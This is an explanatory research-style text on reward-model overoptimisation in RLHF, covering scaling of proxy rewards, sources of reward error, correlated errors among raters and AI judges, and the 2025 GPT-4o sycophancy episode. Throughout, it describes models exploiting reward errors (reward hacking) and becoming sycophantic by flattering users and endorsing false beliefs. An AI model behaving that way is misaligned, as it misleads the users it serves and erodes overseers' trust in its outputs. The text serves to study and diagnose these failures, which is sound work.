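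Treating rewards as independent is a strong simplification, since real reward models learn features that carry over from one response to another, so the experiments are important. Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward. Their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy achieved.

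Curves of the form a + b·f(M) were fitted to ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The table shows how much of the variation each function explained for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy under best-of-n sampling. In the noisy version, the labels were random draws from a Bradley–Terry model, and about a third of them differed from the gold model's actual preference.

| f(M) | R², exact labels | R², noisy labels |
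|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

√log M also fit the larger proxies with exact labels well (0.989 and 0.972). The results clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M over this range, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less clearly. Statistical tests favour √log M for the larger proxies with exact labels, while log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better when labels are noisy.

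Under either function, true reward rises slowly as comparisons are added. Under the √log M rule, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add only about 30% as much true reward as going from 600 to 300,000 did. To repeat that earlier gain, a developer would need about 1.2 billion comparisons. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but even under the log M rule, each tenfold increase in comparisons adds only a fixed amount of true reward.

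In the rule, M is the number of comparisons, regardless of who made them. If a developer recruits more people and so collects more comparisons, the larger dataset should allow somewhat more optimisation before the gains run out. The improvement would be just as slow if the extra comparisons came from the original raters. However, Aouad and colleagues added data by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the gains in their experiment reflect a wider range of prompts as well as more comparisons.

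### The limits of synthetic gold rewards

A gold reward makes the true objective easy to measure by replacing it with a neural network. Gao and colleagues say the main omission is the gap between the labels people give and what they want. Raters may choose a response that only looks right. In the synthetic experiments, such a choice would count as correct by definition, so the results probably omit some of the overoptimisation that occurs with human labels.

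One of the paper's examples shows that a gold score is not the same as quality. The prompt is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. At n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge.

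The numbers also may not transfer. In the earlier experiment, the gold model and the proxies all belonged to the GPT-3 family, so their errors may have been correlated in ways that a human's and a reward model's would not be. Gao and colleagues also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and that the trends might break down for more capable systems. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family, but instead of training policies, they simulated the result of training by reweighting responses from the starting model. They left human preferences to future work.

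The same rise and fall occurs with human judges. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports experiments in which people judged summaries from policies optimised to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted the opposite, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The study measured far fewer points than the synthetic ones did, enough to confirm the general shape of the curve but too few to show how many human comparisons would support a given KL budget.

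## Telling the two problems apart

When people dislike what an optimised model writes, the developer has to work out whether the wrong people rated the responses or the reward model predicted its raters' preferences inaccurately. Both faults can produce the same bad output, but they need different fixes. Splitting the error in a learned reward into three parts makes the difference easier to see.

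### Three sources of error

Take two responses, A and B. Comparisons determine only relative rewards, so each symbol below stands for A's lead over B, with all four leads on one common scale:

- **T** is the lead according to the target, which means the considered preferences of the target population, combined by the stated rule.
- **P** is the lead according to the considered preferences of the rater pool, combined by the same rule.
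- **L** is the lead that a perfect learner would infer from unlimited labels by that pool.
- **r** is the lead in the trained reward model.

The total error is then

r − T = (P − T) + (L − P) + (r − L)

P − T is the representation bias. L − P is the labelling error, which arises when raters choose responses they would reject on reflection, or when the reward combines their choices by a different rule from the stated one (for example, by Borda count when the developer wanted average utility). r − L is the fitting error, which comes from too few comparisons, a model that cannot express the pattern in them, and responses unlike any that the raters compared. The labelling and fitting errors add up to the proxy error, r − P, which is the reward's error relative to the pool's own preferences.

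Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. Response A praises the plan, and response B points out its main flaw.

| | A's lead over B | Error added |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | −1.0 | |
| Pool's considered preferences | −0.6 | Representation bias: +0.4 |
| Unlimited labels from the pool | +0.2 | Labelling error: +0.8 |
| Trained reward model | +0.5 | Fitting error: +0.3 |

The target population prefers B, but the reward model scores A higher. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the KL coefficient β is 0.5, optimising an error-free reward would make A 0.14 times as likely as B. Representation bias multiplies this ratio by 2.2, labelling error by 5.0 and fitting error by 1.8, so A ends up 2.7 times as likely as B. The optimiser receives only the final score and treats all three errors the same way.

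A perfectly representative pool would remove the representation bias. If the other errors stayed the same, A would still be 1.2 times as likely as B at β = 0.5, and 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1. A new pool might make different mistakes, which could make the other errors larger or smaller, but recruiting from more groups does not by itself reduce them. When the three errors have opposite signs and partly cancel, removing one can increase the total error on that response.

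### Why unlimited labels are not enough

Labelling error can persist when the annotators change, but it is easy to overlook because, like representation bias, it comes from people. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object. The judges saw only two-dimensional images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object. A more diverse group of judges would have made the same mistake with those images, but a second camera angle would probably have helped.

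Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and argue that raters do the same. In two datasets of human ratings, dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that change may be representation bias, since dropping raters also changes whose views count. Who the raters are and how well they answer can therefore be hard to separate in practice.

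Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that raters may understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they can choose different responses without disagreeing about what makes a good answer. Checking each rater for consistency will not reveal this, because both may apply their own reading every time. The developer needs to write a clearer question.

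Labelling error can cause overoptimisation even without the other two errors. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Their theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score, so there is no fitting error. They prove that the effect of weak optimisation on sycophancy depends on the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses, while the effect of strong optimisation depends increasingly on the highest-scoring responses. The effect can therefore reverse as optimisation gets stronger.

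Suppose a user states a false belief. Half of the starting model's responses correct it, a quarter agree tactfully and a quarter agree crudely. On reflection, everyone in the target population values a correction at 1, tactful agreement at 0 and crude agreement at −1. But when they rate quickly, they choose tactful agreement over a correction 55% of the time, and crude agreement over a correction 1% of the time. With unlimited labels, the reward model then scores tactful agreement 0.2 above a correction and crude agreement 4.6 below one.

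| | Corrections | Tactful agreement | Crude agreement | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Optimised, β = 1 | 62% | 38% | 0.3% | 0.62 |
| Optimised, β = 0.1 | 21% | 79% | almost none | 0.21 |

Light optimisation removes the crude flattery, and the true value rises. Stronger optimisation then replaces corrections with tactful flattery, and the true value falls below where it started. In this example, the annotators are the entire target population and the reward model predicts their choices exactly, so neither a wider pool nor more comparisons would help.

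Shapira and colleagues looked for the same tilt in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. In a separate best-of-n test, drawing more samples increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

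The paper suggests that sycophancy reflects what raters prefer rather than a failure of reward modelling. Its theory supports this claim for an ideal reward model. The experiment is less conclusive because real reward models also have fitting error, and the scores alone cannot show how much of the bias towards sycophancy came from the raters.

### Four cases and two questions

A developer can diagnose an optimised model's output by asking whether the pool's own raters would reject it after careful inspection, and whether only people outside the pool object to it. The table gives the expected answers for each combination of a representative or narrow pool and an accurate or exploitable reward. A reward is "accurate" here if its proxy error is small on the responses that optimisation reaches.

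| Case | Pool's raters, after careful inspection | People outside the pool | Effect of a representative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative pool, exploitable reward | Reject the output | Also reject it | None, since the pool is already representative |
| Narrow pool, accurate reward | Approve | Many object | Removes the main fault |
| Narrow pool, exploitable reward | Reject the output | Reject it, some for further reasons | Removes part of the error |
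| Representative pool, accurate reward | Approve on the whole | Approve on the whole | None needed |

In the gold-reward experiments, the reward was exploitable even though there was no representation bias. The mostly secular pool that rated replies to a bereaved user is an example of representation bias without an exploitable reward.

Most real systems probably have both faults to some degree. A system can avoid both only up to some KL budget, because a policy that moves far enough from its starting point will reach responses for which the comparisons give no guidance. Even within that budget, some people will object, because no single ranking can satisfy people who want opposite things.

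The target population's satisfaction can rise and then fall in any of the first three cases, so this curve alone does not identify the fault. The developer also needs to plot the annotators' own careful judgement of the output. If the annotators keep approving while the target population's satisfaction falls, the fault is representation bias. If the annotators' approval falls too, there is a proxy error.

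The developer can distinguish fitting error from labelling error by asking the original raters to compare optimised responses with ordinary ones twice, first under the same conditions as when they supplied the training data, and then with more time, reference material and a chance to discuss their choices. If the raters reject the optimised responses the first time, the reward model has mispredicted their choices, which points to fitting error. If they prefer the optimised responses the first time but reject them the second, the fault is labelling error.

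Approval after careful inspection is weaker evidence than rejection, because a pool of annotators can approve a bad response when none of them can find the mistake. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

Objections from outsiders can also be misleading. Suppose a pool of laypeople approves some medical advice and doctors object to it. The doctors may want the same thing as the laypeople but know that the advice is dangerous, even though the disagreement looks like representation bias. To find out, the developer can explain the doctors' objection to the original raters. If the raters change their minds, they had made a mistake. If they understand the objection and still prefer the advice, the two groups probably have different preferences.

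### Where the two problems overlap

A policy can exploit representation bias as it exploits other errors. Suppose nobody in the pool uses a screen reader, software that reads text aloud to blind people. The raters slightly prefer answers with tables and decorative symbols, and would still prefer them however long they reflected. Ordinary responses contain few of these features, so the raters and blind users largely agree about which responses are better. Optimisation then fills the answers with symbols until blind users can hardly follow them. A test on ordinary responses would have missed most of the representation bias, because optimisation moved the policy towards responses on which the two groups disagree.

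A wider pool helps here because blind raters supply information that the old comparisons lacked, and the reward for symbols falls. It may not fall far enough if blind raters are 2% of the pool and the reward follows the majority. In that case, the developer also has to change how raters' judgements are combined.

Whether this counts as "reward hacking" depends on whose approval matters. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the term for behaviour that earns reward in a way the principal (whoever the system is meant to serve) would not endorse. The unreadable answers are therefore reward hacking if the principal is the whole target population, but not if it is the rater pool, which asked for such answers. The paper uses "overoptimisation" more narrowly, for a measurable decline on a stronger evaluation signal. Neither term specifies which error the policy exploited.

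When raters reward flattery, they are usually making a mistake. If people enjoy praise in the moment but would not want a model trained to give it, their labels don't reflect their own preferences, and sampling more people with the same weakness will not correct this. A wider pool could help if some of the new raters were less easily flattered, but the improvement would come from their better judgement, which a developer could also look for directly. If people still wanted flattery after careful thought, giving it to them would not be an error relative to a target defined by their preferences, and anyone who objected would be disagreeing with the choice of target.

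### How surveys classify the problems

Casper and colleagues keep the problems apart in their survey of RLHF's limitations by sorting them into difficulties with collecting human feedback, training the reward model and training the policy. They also distinguish "tractable" problems, which better methods could address within RLHF, from "fundamental" ones, which only something other than RLHF could fully overcome.

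They call the difficulty of selecting representative raters tractable, but they class several other problems as fundamental. Two of these, people's inability to judge difficult work and the ease with which a model can mislead them, cause labelling error. A third, the use of one reward function for a diverse society, causes labelling error only when the reward combines people's choices by a different rule from the stated one. If it follows the stated rule, some people will still be unhappy with the result, but their objection is to the target. The fundamental problems also include reward models that generalise badly "even from correctly-labeled training data", which is fitting error, and the reward hacking that follows from optimising any imperfect reward. On their account, then, a developer could solve the recruitment problem and still face the others.

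Sycophancy appears in the survey under raters' harmful opinions, under raters being misled, and under the behaviour of the policy itself. The word describes what a model does, which more than one error can produce, so a developer who finds sycophancy still has to look for the cause.

Liu and colleagues make the same distinction statistically. They treat differences between raters as a question of whose preferences to estimate, and reward hacking as a question of what happens when a developer optimises the estimate. They say the relevant measure for reward hacking is the utility lost on the response that optimisation selects, rather than the average error over the comparisons.

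The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the lines less clearly, defining label noise with the sentence "Annotators may make mistakes or disagree." It also says that some tasks have no single correct preference, so it does not treat all disagreement as error. But mistakes and disagreement need different treatment, because averaging over many raters can reduce random mistakes, while doing so when the raters want different things hides a choice about whom to serve.

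### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after adding a very broad source of feedback to its reward. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, the release finished on 25 April and the company began to reverse it on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

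OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's "early assessment", this and other changes, including some to memory and to how recent the data was, may have combined to cause the problem. It believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift.

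Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy and decided to release the model. The company later called this the wrong decision.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This suggests a labelling error. If users approved of individual replies that they would not have endorsed after careful inspection, their labels were wrong even by their own standards. Someone who asked only whether outsiders objected might have diagnosed representation bias instead, because the users liked the model and the experts who had doubts were not part of the sample. The weighting also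 mattered, since the same clicks would have done less harm with less influence on the total reward.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, compared with InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors. Feedback from this far larger and more varied group did not prevent the failure and probably contributed to it. This is good evidence against the idea that a broad enough source of feedback makes a reward safe to optimise.

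The episode is much weaker evidence about a representative pool. People choose whether to click, and those who do may differ from those who don't. OpenAI does not say how many users clicked, who they were or how it selected their feedback, so representation bias may have been large as well. It also did not publish a comparison between otherwise identical models trained with and without the new signal. A representative sample of users might have given better feedback, but it would have had the same problem if its members also tended to reward agreement in the moment.

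ChatGPT users also differ from paid raters in that they judge replies to their own messages, and someone who has just stated a false belief may well prefer the reply that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. If they are right, a small independent pool could give a less sycophantic reward than millions of users rating their own conversations. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies might save money by taking data from product users, and that the result could be biased.

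OpenAI partly conflated the two problems in its first response. The steps it listed after the failure included training changes to steer the model away from sycophancy, but also new ways to include "broader, democratic feedback" that would reflect diverse cultural values. Such feedback could help with a separate problem the company raised, that one default personality cannot suit everyone, but it would not stop people from rewarding flattery. OpenAI's longer account, published three days later, does not repeat the proposal. Its main remedies are tests for sycophancy before release, more weight on expert testers' judgement, and a willingness to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when users seem to like it.

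## Reward errors that remain when the raters change

Replacing or enlarging the pool of raters cannot by itself make a reward safe to optimise, because averaging over raters removes only the errors that differ between them. Raters and reward models also share some errors. Optimisation favours the responses that benefit from these shared errors, so it can still exploit the reward.

A rater's error here is a judgement that they would reject on reflection, so raters who simply want different things have made no error.

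### What averaging removes

Suppose J raters each score a response and the developer averages the scores. Across the responses a model might write, each rater's errors average zero and have variance σ², and the errors of two raters have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ², all divided by J²:

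variance of the average error = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

If the raters' errors were uncorrelated, the variance would be σ²/J. We can therefore ask how many raters with uncorrelated errors would do as well as the actual pool:

effective number of raters = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ = 0.2, 100 raters count as about 4.8 independent raters, and adding more can't raise that above 5, because the limit is 1/ρ.

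| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The ceiling exists because each rater's error has two parts. Shared error, such as a bias toward confident prose, has variance ρσ². Rater-specific error, such as misreading a sentence, has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over J raters divides the variance of the rater-specific error by J but does not reduce the shared error.

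### Why optimisation finds shared errors

If ρ is 0.2 and σ² is 1, shared error makes up 20% of a single rater's error variance. Averaging 100 raters shrinks the rater-specific variance to 0.008 but leaves the shared variance at 0.2, so shared error makes up 96% of the average's error variance. If true quality and both kinds of error are independent and normally distributed, shared error also makes up about 96% of the expected error in the highest-scoring response, by the same reasoning as in the earlier best-of-n example. This holds even if the optimiser is no better at finding shared errors than other errors, because little other error remains.

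In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) consider a group of judges who score K responses and a developer who keeps the response with the highest average score. They show that if the average error has variance v, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v · log K) in expectation. This limit assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. It leaves out any error that applies equally to every response to a prompt, because such an error cannot change which response wins.

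The table gives this limit for σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2.

| Raters | Best of 100 responses | Best of 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| 100 | 1.38 | 1.96 |
| Unlimited | 1.36 | 1.92 |

Going from one rater to 100 more than halves the limit on the overstatement. Adding unlimited raters beyond that lowers the limit by only 2%, and drawing 120 responses instead of 100 would cancel that reduction. The true overstatement can be well below the limit, and in Afrin and Shihab's simulations it never exceeded 56% of the limit.

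### Why disagreement does not reveal shared errors

Looking for responses on which raters disagree does not reveal the errors they share. Under the same assumptions, the expected spread of the raters' scores around their average is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which contains only rater-specific error. As ρ rises, the raters agree more, but their average becomes less reliable. With 100 raters and σ² = 1, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces the spread from 0.79 to 0.10 and increases the variance of the average error from 0.21 to 0.90.

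No statistic computed from the scores alone can separate an answer's quality from an error that all the raters share. Suppose five raters all give a confident answer a score of 2. The answer may deserve a 2, or it may deserve a 0 and all five overrated it by 2. The scores are the same either way. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. Telling the cases apart requires further assumptions or another way of checking the answer, such as looking up the fact or running the code.

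The outside check also has to be accurate, because its mistakes look exactly like errors the judges share. If the judges' errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.2, and the check has independent errors with variance 0.5, the judges' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.47. Two checks whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors would solve the problem, because the two comparisons would then have only the judges' errors in common. Such checks are hard to find for open-ended writing. When Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models as checks, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

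### From a group of judges to a pool of raters

Afrin and Shihab analysed a setting where all judges score the same responses, and their study included no human evaluation. RLHF usually gives each comparison to one rater and trains one reward model on everyone's choices. Fitting the model to many similar comparisons averages across raters, so rater-specific errors tend to cancel, while the model learns the errors that raters share. The result about disagreement also applies here, since we cannot tell from the raters' choices alone whether they share a preference or a mistake.

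There are two important differences. In a rater pool, J is the number of raters whose comparisons inform the score of a particular response, which may be far smaller than the pool. The reward model also has a fitting error of its own. If this error has variance φ² and is independent of the raters' errors, the total is approximately

error variance of the reward = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J + φ²

With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.2 and φ² = 0.3, the total is 0.58 for ten raters and 0.50 for 1,000. Even if the raters shared no errors, the total could not fall below 0.3. More comparisons may reduce the fitting error, but for a given set of comparisons, φ² does not depend on how many people made them.

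### How strongly errors correlate

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured ρ for ten AI judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, on 1,133 pairs of responses to questions with known answers. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key could have inflated this correlation, but it stayed between 0.208 and 0.226 when they randomly reversed 1% to 10% of the reference labels. This test doesn't rule out inflation from systematic mistakes in the key.

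More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly on 91% to 93% of a 400-pair subset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies.

Similarly, Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine judges counted as 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same items about 5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one of the roughly 1,000 test items.

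None of these figures applies directly to people, who may share fewer errors than language models do. But raters in the same project read the same instructions, see the same screen and often work at the same pace. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift raters' judgements in correlated ways. If so, raters from thirty countries who worked under the same conditions could still share the resulting errors. The paper proposes a way to audit for this but doesn't measure how often it happens.

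### Errors that come from the reward model

A reward model starts out as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this earlier learning survives. They had ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, score single-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to the words before any preference training.

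The ten models had different training histories, so Christian and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained a small Llama and a small Gemma on the same comparisons, about 77,000 of them, with identical settings. The gap between the two models narrowed at first, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed.

In further runs with up to 106,000 comparisons, more data narrowed the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen differed from the other two. A public pair of Llama and Gemma reward models also showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

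The two models in the controlled test learned from the same choices, so the raters cannot be the cause of the difference between them. At least one of the models must have departed from what the comparisons supported, and a developer could not have detected this by examining the raters. However, the test was limited to one-word answers, models with two or three billion parameters and a single contrast between values, and it did not include training a policy to see how far optimisation would exploit the difference.

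Reward models can also exaggerate weak patterns in the comparisons. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied five features that can make an answer look better than it is: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while changing the rest as little as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs per feature.

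The four reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They conflicted most often on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time. For lists, they conflicted only about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too.

The team then examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, the original raters had chosen that response 54.4% of the time, a slight preference at most. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. This suggests the models turned weak tendencies in the training data into strong rules.

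The 39.4% reflects more than fitting error. The people who judged the rewritten answers had not rated the training data, so some of the conflict may come from differences between the two groups. A majority vote of three is also a noisy standard, since raters typically agree on only about three comparisons in four.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show in *Helping or Herding?* how optimisation exploits errors that several reward models share. They trained sets of five small reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the sample of text it learns from. In best-of-n sampling for a summarisation task, the share of summaries that beat the starting model's rose from 85.3% with one reward model to 90% with the average of five that had different pretraining seeds. Averaging had partly cancelled the errors that differed between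 the models.

Averaging did not prevent other errors, because every reward model in the set rewarded them. On a chat task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in list format, but after reinforcement learning against the five-model average, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. On the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

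Raters chose list-format answers no more often than they rejected them, so a simple preference for lists cannot explain the result. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moved the policy far from the responses raters had compared, where all five reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same way. Because the models also shared an architecture and a set of comparisons, the experiment cannot show which of these caused the common error.

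### Errors that come from the data

The prefix-bias experiments are evidence against blaming the base model too much. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of responses and measured how the reward changed. They mainly used answers to questions on Reddit, with upvotes standing in for raters' preferences.

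A reward model built on Llama 2 and trained on legal-advice questions scored pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with "I am a woman." It gave that answer the higher score 98.8% of the time. When the researchers added the sentence only to the less popular of two different answers, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues also prompted the base models to choose the better response before any preference training. Each model had different preferences. One strongly preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", for example, while another preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the models' preferences became similar, especially for gender. When trained on a dataset of machine-written responses instead, the models preferred answers with no such statement. Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the bias came from the training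 data.

Christian and colleagues also found that preference training brings models closer together, so the two results differ mainly in how far the models converge. One possible explanation is that the base model's tendencies persist more when the comparisons contain no strong pattern to override them. The training methods may matter too, since Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much the models could change.

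Even when an error comes from the data, different raters may not correct it, because the data include the responses being compared as well as the raters' choices. Kumar and colleagues note that their opening statements do not reflect how developers collect preference data, so the reward models were probably generalising from other features of the Reddit answers. New voters who saw the same answers might have produced a similar bias.

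### How much a wider pool helps

The best objection to the argument, and a correct one, is that ρ is not fixed. People with different backgrounds may make different mistakes, so a wider pool could have a lower ρ and a higher ceiling. Lowering ρ can help much more than adding similar annotators.

Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.3 between raters from the same group and 0.1 between raters from different groups. With very many raters divided equally among G groups, the average correlation is 0.3/G + 0.1(1 − 1/G). The last column below sets σ² = 1 and adds a fitting error with variance 0.3 to the raters' error.

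| Groups | Average correlation | Highest effective number | Error variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 7.1 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.40 |

Recruiting from five groups instead of one more than doubles the effective number of raters, which no amount of recruiting within one group could do. It reduces the error variance of the reward by about a quarter. Under Afrin and Shihab's limit, the developer could then draw about 530 responses instead of 100 for the same possible overstatement. This benefit postpones overoptimisation but does not prevent it. Two-thirds of the remaining error variance comes from the reward model, and most of the rest is error that all the groups share.

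Tests with AI judges show a similar pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026), a product-labelling project for online shops, used 21 judge configurations. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across different families. By the formula, 21 judges from one family would count as 1.8 independent judges, and 21 from different families as 2.7.

Hossain and colleagues got a larger gain in the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones. Yet the majority vote of this mixed group was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. The effective number measures how much averaging helps, but a group also needs accurate members, so adding raters who make different mistakes is less useful if they make many more of them.

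Demographic variety does not guarantee different mistakes. De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, studied the averages of people's numerical judgements. They found that a small diverse crowd does better than a homogeneous one only when people's social identity predicts their judgements and the effect is at least moderate in size. The direction of the errors also matters, because averaging two groups that both guess too high still gives a guess that is too high.

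How people make a judgement may matter more than who they are. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports benefits from combining intuitive judgements with analytical ones. In one of its studies, enlarging a crowd beyond 20 people barely changed accuracy. Both papers concern estimates with correct answers, so their results may not transfer to comparisons of chatbot responses. But they suggest that a developer who wants less correlated errors should vary how raters work as well as where they come from, for instance by giving some raters more time.

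A wider pool can help when the original raters share a mistake that others would notice. If none of them speaks Hindi well, they may all approve fluent but wrong translations whose errors Hindi speakers would catch. But the new raters, like the blind raters in the earlier example, need enough influence on the reward. If 95 laypeople each overrate the same dangerous medical advice by 2 points and five doctors score it correctly, the average is still 1.9 points too high.

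Changing the raters does not directly remove errors that come from the reward model. In the gold-reward experiments, these errors remained even though the labels were correct by definition. Conflicting raters might even increase them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports, as an initial observation, that reward models in early experiments tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format when the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences.

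A wider pool also cannot correct the scores of responses unlike any that raters have compared. For those responses J is effectively zero, and the score depends on how the model extrapolates. Two of the studies reduced such errors without recruiting more raters. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each comparison, added random opening statements to the responses and kept the original choice. This greatly reduced the statements' effect on accuracy, with little loss of overall performance.

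Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons that ranked the originally preferred response above a version of the rejected one rewritten to contain more jargon, vagueness or another of the five features. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about five points for lists and about four for flattery, where the correction went too far. The new comparisons relied on the same human choices and helped by covering responses that had been missing from the data.

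## The argument that a broader rater pool raises reward-model variance

If a broader pool only left some errors in place, recruiting one would at least do no harm. A stronger argument holds that it makes overoptimisation worse, because people who disagree produce noisier data. The argument has four premises:

1. A broader pool contains raters who disagree more.
2. Disagreement makes the labels more variable.
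3. More variable labels raise the variance of the learned reward.
4. A learned reward with higher variance contains larger errors, so optimisation exploits it sooner.

Each premise is true under some conditions. Together they seem more convincing than they are, partly because researchers use "variance" for three different things.

### Three meanings of "variance"

Premise 4 is about estimation variance, which is how much the learned reward would change if the developer collected the data or trained the model again. For example, a response might score 1 on average over many runs but anywhere from 0 to 2 in a single run. In any one run, the reward model overrates some responses by chance, and optimisation favours them.

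Disagreement is the real difference between raters' preferences. Unlimited labels from unlimited raters would eliminate estimation variance from the data, but people would disagree as much as before. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust rewards to individual raters, points out that a model trained on everyone's choices fits an average rater who may not resemble anyone in the pool. Such a model can be accurate overall, and its estimate of the average can be stable, even when it predicts individual raters less well.

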